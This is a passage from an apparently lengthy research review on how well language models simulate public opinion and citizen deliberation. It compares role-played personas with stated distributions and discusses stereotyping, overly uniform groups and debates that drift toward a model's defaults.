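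Narrowing does the most damage where people disagree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models before and after alignment training, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating every option as equally likely. Alignment training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit was smaller on more divisive questions, and on the most divisive ones the aligned models did worse than before the training. The change from benefit to harm came at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Many contested policies divide the public more evenly than that.

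Hu and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes models better at following the task but also makes their answers too concentrated. That is probably right, but the pretrained models may have done better on divided questions partly because they spread their answers evenly when they knew little. An even spread matches a 50–50 split perfectly, even if the model knows nothing about the public, and the pretrained models had low scores overall. The researchers also used different methods for the two kinds of model. They read the pretrained models' answers from their internal probabilities but asked the aligned models to state percentages.

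### Describing the public instead of playing it

Asking a model for percentages largely avoids the narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this with 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, with race, sex, age, education, income and party drawn from real respondents. In the other, they gave it no personas and asked it once how the population would answer. The error was 46% with personas and 22% without them.

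The researchers found the cause by repeating their calls to the model. They asked for an answer 50 times for each of 100 combinations of persona and question, and in 57 of those combinations the model gave the same answer every time. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't solve the problem, as it left the error at 48%.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same advantage within groups. They used 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each question, GPT-4o-mini played a member of each group 20 times and, separately, stated the group's distribution of answers once. The stated distribution was closer to the real one in 77% of the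 1,680 combinations of question and group. It also had about the right spread, while the role-play often produced 20 identical answers. Role-play was closer in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous.

These two studies used aligned models. Grief-Albert and colleagues tried both methods on three models before and after alignment training. The table gives the average error in steps on a four-point answer scale. Treating all four options as equally likely gives an error of 0.582.

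| Model | Role-play, pretrained | Role-play, aligned | Describing, pretrained | Describing, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

When aligned models played individual citizens, two of the three did worse than treating all the options as equally likely, and the third did barely better. Mazeika and colleagues also had an aligned model play individual citizens, though they used a larger model and a different kind of question. For the two larger of the three models, the best method was to have the aligned version describe the public, and for the smallest it was to have the pretrained version play citizens. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger aligned model, had an error of only 0.267 when describing the public, but its pretrained version hasn't been released, so nobody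 outside Anthropic can test it for comparison.

For a simulated assembly whose members only vote, these results suggest dropping the role-play. The training described by Mazeika and colleagues needs a share of votes for each question, and the model can state that share directly. The developer could ask for the share $d_g$ in each group $g$ and weight it by the group's real share of the population, $w_g$:

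$$\hat{p} = \sum_g w_g\,d_g$$

The 2025 experiment would have needed about 12,700 calls instead of 76,000 if it had used a single national estimate for each question. Separate estimates for six groups would have taken about as many calls as the original, and the developer could have used real figures for party membership, including people who belong to neither party. The result would also be easier to label honestly, since it would clearly be a model's estimate of public opinion, not a vote.

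An assembly that deliberates still needs individual citizens. A developer with access to a pretrained model could use it to simulate them, though such models are awkward to work with. Lyman and colleagues found that most of their pretrained models gave the four words and then kept writing, and one usually stopped after a single word.

With an aligned model, varying the prompt helps somewhat. Jang, Kim and Lee randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona description, which reduced the error from 46% to 36%. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more realistic, so the extra variety wasn't just noise. But adding just any variety isn't enough. *More Is Not More* (2026) tested different personas and ways of letting simulated people interact, and found that simpler alternatives couldn't replace structured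 design.

Developers should report whichever method they choose along with the results. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from models, using 32 million simulated responses, and noted that the field still has no standard practice.

### Is the knowledge missing, or only the method?

On an optimistic reading of these results, the model has learned what people think, and a better question recovers the knowledge that role-play loses. But the model may instead have learned a skewed picture of the public, in which case a better question would only elicit that skewed picture more accurately.

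A developer can separate the two by splitting the error. For question $i$, let $h_i$ be the real share in favour, $s_i$ the role-played share and $d_i$ the share the model states when asked to describe the public. Then

$$s_i-h_i=(s_i-d_i)+(d_i-h_i)$$

The first part is the difference between the model's answers when it describes the public and when it role-plays citizens, and the second is the error in its description. In the carbon tax example, real support was 50%, and support in the simulated assembly was 62%. If the same model estimated public support at 55% when asked to describe it, then 7 of the 12 points of error came from the role-play and 5 came from the description.

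The best evidence for the optimistic reading comes from Jang, Kim and Lee, who found that role-play didn't fail mainly on questions where the model knew little. Across the 100 questions, the error in the model's description had almost no correlation with the error in its role-play. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, its error was 34% when describing and 49% when role-playing, so the role-play was losing something that the model could state.

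But when the model described the public, an error of 22% remained, nearly half of the original error. In the study by Gong and colleagues, descriptions were least accurate for conservatives. The average error in a group's mean answer was about 15% of the response scale. Being very conservative added 6.5 percentage points to that error compared with being moderate, while being very liberal added 1.3. The researchers measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the model may have made conservatives seem too liberal or exaggerated their views.

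Hu and colleagues also used stated percentages and found that accuracy fell most for groups defined by religious practice. They chose questions on which groups differed most, so this loss is close to a worst case. Still, Santurkar and colleagues had found that pretrained models matched frequent churchgoers poorly too, so missing knowledge is a plausible cause.

Asking a model to describe how people answer doesn't fully show what it has learned, either. Hu and colleagues found that when even the best models estimated how people answer questions about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies, they often did worse than treating all options as equally likely. The researchers suspect that alignment training suppresses such answers. If so, the models may have learned how people answer these questions but fail to report it when describing them, too.

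On this evidence, the optimistic reading explains why simulated citizens are so uniform, and the pessimistic one explains why making them more varied won't make them accurate. Which reading holds for pass-through is still open, because these studies measured how far the simulated answers were from real opinion and didn't test whether the errors leaned towards the model's default. A developer could find out by calculating pass-through twice, once with the shares from role-played citizens and once with the shares the model gives when it describes the public. If only the role-played figure is high, changing the method should help. If both are high, the model's description of the public leans the same way, and asking differently probably won't fix it.

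Such a test needs questions whose answers weren't in the model's training data. Gong and colleagues used a survey published in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. They think it unlikely that the training data included the results broken down by group, but they can't rule it out. A model that describes the public well on familiar polling questions may partly be reproducing published polls. Most of the 12,746 comparisons in the 2025 assembly have probably never appeared in a published poll.

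## How far are simulated publics from real ones?

A simulated public can come within about three percentage points of a real vote overall and still be off by more than ten points for men. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that the totals are often decent but the groups within them are too uniform, too far apart or wrong. It's harder to say whether these errors amount to bias laundering, because few researchers recorded how their models answered without a persona. The available evidence suggests that the model's own leaning explains some of the errors but not others.

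### Good averages, then doubts

Interest in replacing survey respondents with language models grew quickly after Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 first-person backstories built from real people's survey records. They had the model vote as each person or list words describing each party's supporters. They called the results "silicon samples" and found that they reproduced patterns in the human data. But as Li, Li and Qiu (2025) point out in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Argyle and colleagues compared the model with people mainly within broad groups, such as races or parties. A model can match people at that level and still get smaller groups wrong.

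Bisbee and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with ChatGPT, using respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020. The average simulated opinions were again close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied much less. The links between people's characteristics and their opinions also changed. Some even reversed, so a trait associated with more support for something in the survey was associated with less support in the simulation.

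Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later research has generally cited Bisbee and colleagues as evidence of how well models reproduce headline figures, and has paid less attention to their warning.

### Three American elections

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, ran one of the most detailed tests. They used everyone in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 election studies who had a complete profile and had reported voting for one of the two main candidates (3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 voters, respectively). The profile listed race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each read the profile and picked a candidate, and the researchers compared each pick with that person's reported vote.

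In 2020, both models got about 85% of individual votes right. Claude's total was off by 3.1 percentage points and Llama's by 1.4. Many pollsters would be happy with errors that small, but the errors for groups of voters were much larger. The table gives Claude's errors in percentage points, and a minus sign means the simulated voters were less Democratic than the real ones. Qi and colleagues report the overall error without a sign, but the figures for men and women show its direction in 2012 and 2020.

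| Election | Men | Women | High school or less | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −8.5 | +3.3 | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| 2016 | −9.4 | +8.6 | −7.6 | 0.1 (direction unclear) |
| 2020 | −10.6 | +3.5 | −10.8 | −3.1 |

In 2016 the model was wrong by about nine points for both men and women, but the errors almost cancelled, so the total looked accurate. Llama also made men and less educated voters too Republican in all three elections. The largest racial error in 2020 was for Native Americans, whom both models made nearly 14 points too Democratic, though that figure is based on only 89 people. Both models were within a point for Black voters.

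These errors don't look like the result of a left lean in the models. Claude's simulated electorate was about three points too Republican in 2012 and 2020. Llama's was about eight points too Republican in 2012, five in 2016, and about one point too Democratic in 2020. The researchers didn't test how either model votes without a profile, but if both share the left lean that Mazeika and colleagues found in most other models, the overall errors mostly ran against it. In the 2024 election simulation, by contrast, every state it got wrong was wrongly given to Harris. Those simulated voters had only demographic descriptions, whereas these profiles stated each voter's ideology, which may leave less room for the model's default.

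Stereotypes explain the errors better. When the prompt gave only a voter's gender, Claude returned one candidate for men and another for women in all 20 repetitions. That made the gender gap 100 points, 18 times the gap in the survey. When the prompt gave the full profile, the simulated gap shrank but was still about 3.6 times the real one.

Leaving gender out of the profile cut Claude's larger gender error from 10.7 points to 6.2, and leaving education out cut its largest education error from 10.9 to 3.9. Accuracy hardly changed. But removing race made the simulated Democratic share among Black voters, which had been nearly right, fall to 18.5 points below the real one. A developer therefore can't fix the simulation by removing all demographics, and can't tell from the profiles alone which items to remove. Qi and colleagues found out by comparing the simulation with real votes.

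They also tried asking for fairness. In one instruction, they told the model to weigh individual factors such as ideology without understating how people of the voter's race or ethnicity tend to vote. With this instruction, Claude's largest racial error rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020. The instruction is based on the assumption that members of an ethnic group share a voting preference, and Claude's votes moved further towards that supposed preference. The instruction didn't mention gender, and the gender errors stayed about as large as before.

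A longer prompt that separated individual factors from community representation reduced Llama's overall error for the 2012 election from 8.3 points to 1.9. But it did so by making every group more Democratic, and men and less educated voters remained too Republican. The researchers also tried altering Llama's internal activity while it answered. For the 2020 election, nearly all the votes that changed as a result went to the Democrat, and the overall error rose from 1.4 points to 6.6.

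### Why a larger assembly repeats the error

A developer who doubts the results from a hundred simulated citizens can easily pay to simulate ten thousand. The larger sample reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the simulator makes every time.

Let $h$ be the real share in favour of a proposal and $s$ the share that the simulator would give with an unlimited number of citizens. An assembly of $n$ independently drawn citizens produces an estimate, $\hat{s}$, whose expected squared error is

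$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{s}-h)^2\right]=(s-h)^2+\frac{s(1-s)}{n}$$

The second term is noise and shrinks as $n$ grows. The first term is the error the simulated citizens share, which doesn't depend on $n$. In the carbon tax example, real support is 50% and simulated support is 62%. The typical error is 12.9 points with a hundred citizens and 12.0 with ten thousand.

The larger assembly can be more misleading. With 50 citizens and a result of 62%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 75%, which includes the real figure. With ten thousand citizens, the interval narrows to between 61% and 63% and excludes it, so a developer who interprets the interval in the usual way will be almost certain of a wrong answer.

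The shared error can be compared with the typical error of a random sample of real people. A perfectly random sample of 17 people has a typical error of about 12 points on an evenly divided question, so on that question 17 real answers are as accurate as an unlimited number of simulated ones. By the same arithmetic, Claude's error of 3.1 points on the 2020 total is typical of a random sample of about 250 people, and its error of 10.6 points for men is typical of about 22. Real surveys aren't perfectly random and have biases of their own, so this comparison makes them look somewhat more accurate than they are.

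Running the same citizen several times and taking the majority vote also fails, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model made independent mistakes 15% of the time, the majority of five runs would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not change the largest racial errors by a statistically significant amount.

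Taking the majority answer across runs for each citizen can also create an error. Qi and colleagues give the example of a group in which 60% of people vote Democratic, simulated by a model that outputs a Democratic vote 60% of the time for each person. Single runs give the correct share on average, but with enough runs per person, the majority is Democratic for everyone and the group comes out at 100%. Averaging the runs avoids this, although it made little difference in their data because the runs rarely disagreed.

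Averaging several models isn't a reliable solution either. If all the models err in the same direction, the average will too, though by no more than the worst of them. Both models here made simulated men too Republican in all three elections.

However, in a study that Qi and colleagues cite, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) found that AI choices matched human choices more consistently for whole groups than for individuals, under several voting rules. This would be expected if many of the individual errors are random. The finding is a fair argument for looking at totals rather than single citizens, though totals don't remove an error that a whole group shares.

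### Minority opinions go missing

Li and colleagues examined how much disagreement remains within small groups when models simulate them. They took two questions from the 2020 election study, on abortion and on unauthorised immigrants, and built 395 personas from the combinations of sex, race, education and religion found in the study. GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered as each persona. The researchers used the models' probabilities for each option instead of sampling answers, so random variation in sampling can't explain the results.

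On abortion, 40% of the real groups were nearly unanimous, meaning over 95% of members chose the same option, compared with 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama. On immigration, 30% of the real groups were nearly unanimous, compared with almost all of the groups simulated by every model except the smallest Llama. The 6,475 respondents were split into 395 groups, so some groups had only a few members, and a group of one is always unanimous. The figures for real groups therefore probably overstate agreement and understate the gap.

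Individual accuracy, the usual measure, hides this problem. Suppose 60% of a group favours a proposal. A simulator that always votes in favour matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. One that votes in favour 60% of the time, as the group does, matches only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A developer who picks the simulator with the best individual accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that leaves out the minority's view.

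With groups weighted by their size, a perfect copy of the public would have scored 0.44 on the abortion question and 0.45 on the immigration question. GPT-4 scored higher, at 0.49 and 0.55. So an accuracy score like the 85% in the election study is weak evidence that a simulated public contains the right amount of disagreement.

Li and colleagues also asked the questions with no persona, so their results can be checked for laundering. On immigration, the model gave much the same answers with no persona, a short one or a long one. But most real respondents also seem to have chosen the model's default answer, the one it gave with no persona, so the model may have been repeating either its own preference or what it had learned about the majority. A question on which the default answer is unpopular would distinguish between these explanations.

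The abortion question fits the laundering account less well, because adding a line about religion to the personas moved the simulated public away from both the model's default answer and the real public. With no persona, GPT-4 mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as did about half of the real respondents. That was still the most common answer when the personas specified sex, race and education. When the researchers added religion, the most common answer across the whole simulated public became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Fewer than a quarter of real respondents held that view.

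### Groups pushed too far apart

Within a group, simulated citizens are too alike. Between groups, they often differ too much.

In a draft paper, Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with the 2021 Cooperative Election Study on 30 policy questions. The models did better than random guessing, and the larger commercial ones were generally the most accurate. But on every issue they relied heavily on the respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics correctly. Their accuracy fell sharply for rarer combinations such as Black Republicans. This weakens one of the main arguments for simulated respondents, that they can stand in for people pollsters struggle to reach.

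Reordering the facts in the prompt, without otherwise changing its wording or content, could move the overall result by ten points or more. Listing age before party changes neither the public's opinion nor the model's leaning, so this kind of error can't be laundering.

The reliance on party matters for the 2025 assembly because party was the only item in each profile that didn't come from data. It also makes the result more sensitive to who happens to get a seat. If real Democrats and Republicans differ by 20 points on a question, replacing one Republican with a Democrat in an assembly of six moves the expected vote by about 3 points, or by 10 if the simulator triples that difference.

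Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models exaggerated differences between groups on less obviously partisan questions too. They tested four models, including Llama-3.3-70B, which played the citizens in the 2025 assembly, on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They measured how much of the variation in real and simulated answers was explained by characteristics such as political views. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. In the survey, the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

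Part of that jump comes from simulated people within a group answering alike, because the percentage rises when variation within groups falls, even if the groups' averages don't change. But the averages moved too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one. In half of the comparisons, the most extreme group in the simulation wasn't the most extreme in the survey. More capable models didn't exaggerate less, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

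The researchers compared each model with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The table predicted 58.9% of individual answers on the American questions. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 56.9% when it had to give a single answer, and no model did better than the table. The table requires survey data on the question, and a developer who had that for every question wouldn't need a simulation. Still, the comparison shows that role-play predicted individual answers no better than demographics did.

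Asking for the probability of each answer brought the simulated totals much closer to the real ones, which is consistent with models being better at describing the public than at role-playing its members. But the simulation still exaggerated groups. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) observes that most personas consist of a few demographic facts or a short summary and leave out psychological traits, values and habits. A model given so little information might rely on stereotypes, though the Korean life stories described earlier show that more detail can introduce new errors.

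Exaggeration alone doesn't favour one side. If simulated conservatives are too conservative and simulated liberals too liberal by the same amount, the total can still be right. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the errors with the models' defaults, so their results are evidence of stereotyping but don't settle whether laundering occurs.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Real people hold odd combinations of views. Someone may want higher taxes on the rich, stricter immigration rules and legal marijuana. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. Most publics have much less of it than politicians do.

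In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas played by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint by how much of the variation in answers lay along a single main direction and by how strongly all the answers depended on one another. The simulated public had substantially more constraint than the real one. Too much of its variation lay along the main direction, and it lacked the secondary patterns in which people agree on one set of issues and disagree on another.

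Demographics also accounted for much more of the constraint in the models, where the links between opinions weakened far more than among real people once the researchers controlled for demographic traits. Real people's opinions are evidently linked for reasons that a list of traits doesn't capture.

Too much constraint favors neither left nor right, so it needn't come from the model's own political leaning. A simulated public could be balanced between left and right and still consist entirely of loyalists. In the 2025 experiment, excess constraint probably did little direct harm to the training targets, because each question used six newly drawn citizens and only the vote shares mattered. It would do more harm in an assembly that had to agree on a package of policies, since citizens with mixed views often make compromise possible. It may also have made the experiment's political map look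 more one-dimensional than real politics, since many of the profiles on the map were of simulated politicians.

### Outside the United States

Chen and colleagues ran the same four models on 16 World Values Survey questions, covering 63 countries, and the results were worse. The lookup table predicted 38.8% of individual answers, while the models predicted 17.0% to 24.9% when giving a single answer.

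Counting only exact matches exaggerates the difference, because many of these questions use ten-point scales, where choosing 7 instead of 8 counts as wrong. On average, Llama-3.3-70B was off by 1.83 points and the table by 1.74, so the models were only slightly worse than the table at getting near a person's answer.

The simulation's errors about group differences are harder to excuse. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the share of real respondents at the high end of the scale differed by less than 5 points between education levels, but by 74 points in the simulation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the simulation picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 72% of comparisons, compared with half in the American data.

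Accuracy also varies between countries. Von der Heyde and colleagues (2024) used a model to predict individual votes in that year's European Parliament elections, and Qi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy differed substantially by country and language. A developer can't assume that a simulator tested in one country will work in another.

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) compared simulated answers with those of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. When three models from different companies role-played respondents, their answers were only about half as spread out as the real ones. Asking each model for the whole distribution at once improved the overall match but made the answers about 30% too spread out, so replacing role-play with stated percentages may overstate how divided people are.

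Özkan also tried to reproduce a past national election from people's values, without telling the models which party each person preferred. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but the simulated individuals gave it 88.0%. When a model gave the national result directly, it assigned only about 5% of the vote to the wrong parties. Özkan attributes this accuracy to memory, since the result was well known before the models' training ended.

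Supporters of two of the parties had nearly identical values in the survey, so the profiles often didn't contain enough information to tell them apart. A model that always makes the safest guess would then assign nearly everyone to the biggest party. This is a simpler explanation for the 88% than a preference for that party, though either is possible. Testing the model without a persona would help to distinguish the two, and so would testing it on an election in which the biggest party was one it disfavoured.

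### Does the model favour the same people every time?

On the simplest account of laundering, a model's answers reflect the views of one group, perhaps liberal graduates, whichever group it is asked to simulate. If so, its simulated publics should be closest to that group on most questions, and models trained on similar text should reflect the views of similar groups.

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) compared models with World Values Survey respondents on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. The group whose real answers a model matched most closely varied by topic and by model, which they called machine bias. The models' answers also differed far too little between groups.

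In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) reproduced these results and extended the test to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They gave each simulation separate scores for how closely it matched each group's answers, whether the differences between groups were the right size, and whether those differences appeared between the right groups.

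Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median score for closeness was about 0.83 out of 1. The median score for whether the right groups differed was about 0.06, where 0 means the simulated pattern was unrelated to the real one. Even models that produced enough variation between groups rarely matched which groups differed in reality. Small groups produce noisy survey figures, which would lower the score of even a perfect simulation, but noise is unlikely to explain a score so close to zero. Da Silva and colleagues also trained models on survey answers from Germany and Mexico. For Mexico, this training brought the national average closer to the survey's but did not make the simulated differences between Mexicans more accurate.

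Differences in the models, the questions and the facts in the prompts may explain why the simulated groups differed too little here but too much in the American studies. Stating someone's ideology in a prompt, for example, can lead a model to stereotype them in a way that stating their marital status may not. A simulator can also make both errors at once, by exaggerating the differences between a few well-known groups while giving nearly the same answers for all the others.

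Machine bias is good evidence against the idea that models always reflect the same group's views. It is weaker evidence against laundering as measured by pass-through, because a model's default answers don't have to match any group's or be consistently left-wing. They might express unusually high trust on one question and unusually strong religious belief on another. If those defaults dominated the assigned persona, the simulated groups would barely differ and the closest real group would change from topic to topic. Boelaert and colleagues found both patterns, but a model that had little information about these groups could also produce them. Asking each model the same four questions without a persona, and checking whether the simulated answers cluster around its replies, would help distinguish a dominant default from a lack of information.

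## What happens when simulated citizens deliberate?

Simulated citizens change their votes readily during a debate, but about as many change when each one can see only its own remarks. In comparisons with two real deliberative events, the simulated changes didn't match the real ones. Discussion gives a real assembly much of its value, but a developer can't count on simulated discussion to correct the errors in a simulated first vote.

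### How a simulated debate works

A program passes a growing transcript between several copies of a model. At each turn, one copy receives its persona, the question and the transcript so far, and writes a few sentences as that person, which the program adds to the transcript. Before the debate and after each round, the program also asks every persona for a vote or a rating. It leaves these answers out of the transcript, so the personas never see them.

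Only the text in the prompt carries over from one turn to the next. A simulated citizen "changes its mind" only in the sense that the model answers the same question differently once the prompt includes a transcript of the deliberation.

### Debaters who drift towards the model

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) simulated debates between American partisans in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. In some debates they added a third speaker whose only persona was "You are an American", to represent the model's default. The speakers rated how serious the problem under debate was from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 40 debates for each setup.

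With GPT-3.5, the plain American held its position and the partisans moved towards it. When it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most, and when it didn't, both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round. The partisans drifted the same way when the researchers removed the plain American, so they weren't just following it. Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas real people tend to become more extreme when they talk to like-minded people.

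A long, polite transcript might weaken any persona, whatever the model's political leaning. To test whether the leaning also had an effect, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. They had a partisan persona answer 100 general political questions 20 times each, then trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. The training took under ten minutes on one graphics card. When they reran the debates with the original life stories, the debaters moved towards the new leaning.

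This is good evidence that a model's leaning can shift a debate in the same direction. It is weaker evidence about the leanings models have by default, because 2,000 partisan answers may also change how a model argues or how well it follows a persona. The three models were also small or old by current standards.

Some drift could be an improvement. Chuang and colleagues (2023) found that simulated speakers tended to converge on scientifically accurate information, as good deliberation should lead them to do. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found that speakers also converged when the questions were purely subjective, and sometimes even moved towards leanings that contradicted climate science.

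### A debate with nobody else in it

Jang and colleagues, whose Korean survey comparison provided the earlier pass-through figures, ran similar debates with six newer models. They used 640 personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and put them in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question. Each persona spoke once in each of three rounds. In a control condition called the sealed monologue, the same personas also spoke three times but saw only their own earlier remarks.

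Across the six models, 41–50% of personas ended a debate on the opposite side from where they started, compared with 39–44% in the monologues. For five of the models, the average number of personas on a given side at the end differed by less than 0.5 between debates and monologues. Asking GPT-6-sol's personas again without a debate or monologue changed 16% of their answers and left the rooms close to evenly split. Much of the movement therefore seems to come from writing an argument, whether or not anyone else takes part.

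The other speakers did have some effect. Individual GPT-6-sol debates differed from their matching monologues by about a third of a person more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Most of that extra difference came from the one question where the personas had been fairly evenly divided.

A reader of the transcripts would probably not notice the problem. Two other models judged that 70% of turns in the first round and 94% in the third responded to a specific earlier point. But the monologues scored at least as well as the debates on justification, respect and attention to the common good. These scores are rough, since two of the researchers who rated a sample of turns agreed only slightly more than chance on how well the speakers justified their views.

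The table shows where GPT-6-sol's debates ended, as the percentage choosing the first option. Every room started at 50%.

| Policy choice | No persona | Personas voting alone | After debate | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over growth | 100 | 90 | 95 | 68 |
| Penalties over voluntary action | 18 | 43 | 42 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 1 | 97 | 99 | 70 |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 100 | 12 | 25 | 51 |
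| Childcare support over better curriculum | 100 | 79 | 93 | 58 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 0 | 11 | 1 | 56 |
| Easier housing loans over newlywed quotas | 49 | 98 | 95 | 53 |

Debate removed the balance of opinion that the researchers had imposed on the rooms, and in every case the result was close to how the personas had voted alone. On four questions, opinion in the rooms moved towards the model's default. On climate adaptation and renewables, it moved sharply away from the default. On housing, it moved from an even split to near unanimity, although the default was almost evenly split.

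The average gap from the survey was 32 points after debate, compared with 30 when the personas voted alone. In the regression used earlier, pass-through was 0.04 before debate and 0.17 after it. Both figures are low, and both are imprecise because they rest on only seven questions. The results for GPT-4.1-mini fit the 2024 finding even less well. Jang and colleagues report results from its balanced rooms on three questions, and on all three the rooms moved further from the model's default.

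On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended with roughly the same view whether they started balanced or unanimous on either side. So the model can determine where a debate settles, even when that view differs from the answer the model gives without a persona. A developer who checked only for drift towards that default answer would miss this.

The drift mostly stopped when the researchers added one line to the first round reminding each persona of its side. Movement fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models. But those personas were mostly sticking to what they had already said. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, hiding a persona's own remarks brought movement back up to 47%, while hiding an ally's made no difference. The developer can therefore control whether the simulated citizens drift, but in neither case are they weighing the other side's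 arguments.

### Six simulated panels against a real one

In 2017, South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the issue and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from real respondents' records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. They matched the sample to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. The personas read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

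The figures below are the percentage for resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| Panel | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
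| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. The debate moved three models closer to the real panel and three further away. The average error was 16 points after reading and 18 after debate, compared with 15 after the monologues.

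The simulated panels became more alike after debate. Their support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% at the start and from 31% to 49% afterward. A developer who treated agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have been most confident after the debate, when all six had the wrong majority.

The percentages also leave out the biggest change in the real panel, where the undecided share fell from 36% to 3%. Among all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%. When Jang and colleagues let the personas reserve judgment, the undecided share at the start ranged from 11% to 67%, depending on the model.

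All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the failure. The researchers also gave the plant a fictional name in case memory was interfering, but this brought no model more than two points closer.

A further test suggests one reason why the debates added so little. The researchers gave each persona an argument against its current view and changed only the argument's stated source. GPT-6-sol's personas switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labeled as their own, about 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. In every model, an argument labeled as another participant's was less persuasive than the same argument with no label.

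The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which included expert presentations, questions and moderators. It consisted of three rounds of short speeches, and on this issue it produced the wrong recommendation. A more elaborate version might do better, but it would cost more to run.

### A briefing in place of a weekend

The second real event is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters together in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built a persona for each participant from 13 personal details. They asked each persona the survey questions, gave it a balanced briefing and asked again without showing it its first answers. The personas had no discussion in the main test, while the real participants had moderated groups and competing experts, which may explain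 some of the difference between their results.

The main result is the change in the average score on five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a fall is supposed to mean less hostility. The average fell by 0.21 among the real participants, 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.42 for Llama-3.3-70B. It barely changed for DeepSeek V3 and rose by 0.50 for GPT-5.1. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the falls for Claude, Gemini and Llama were five to seven times as large as the human one.

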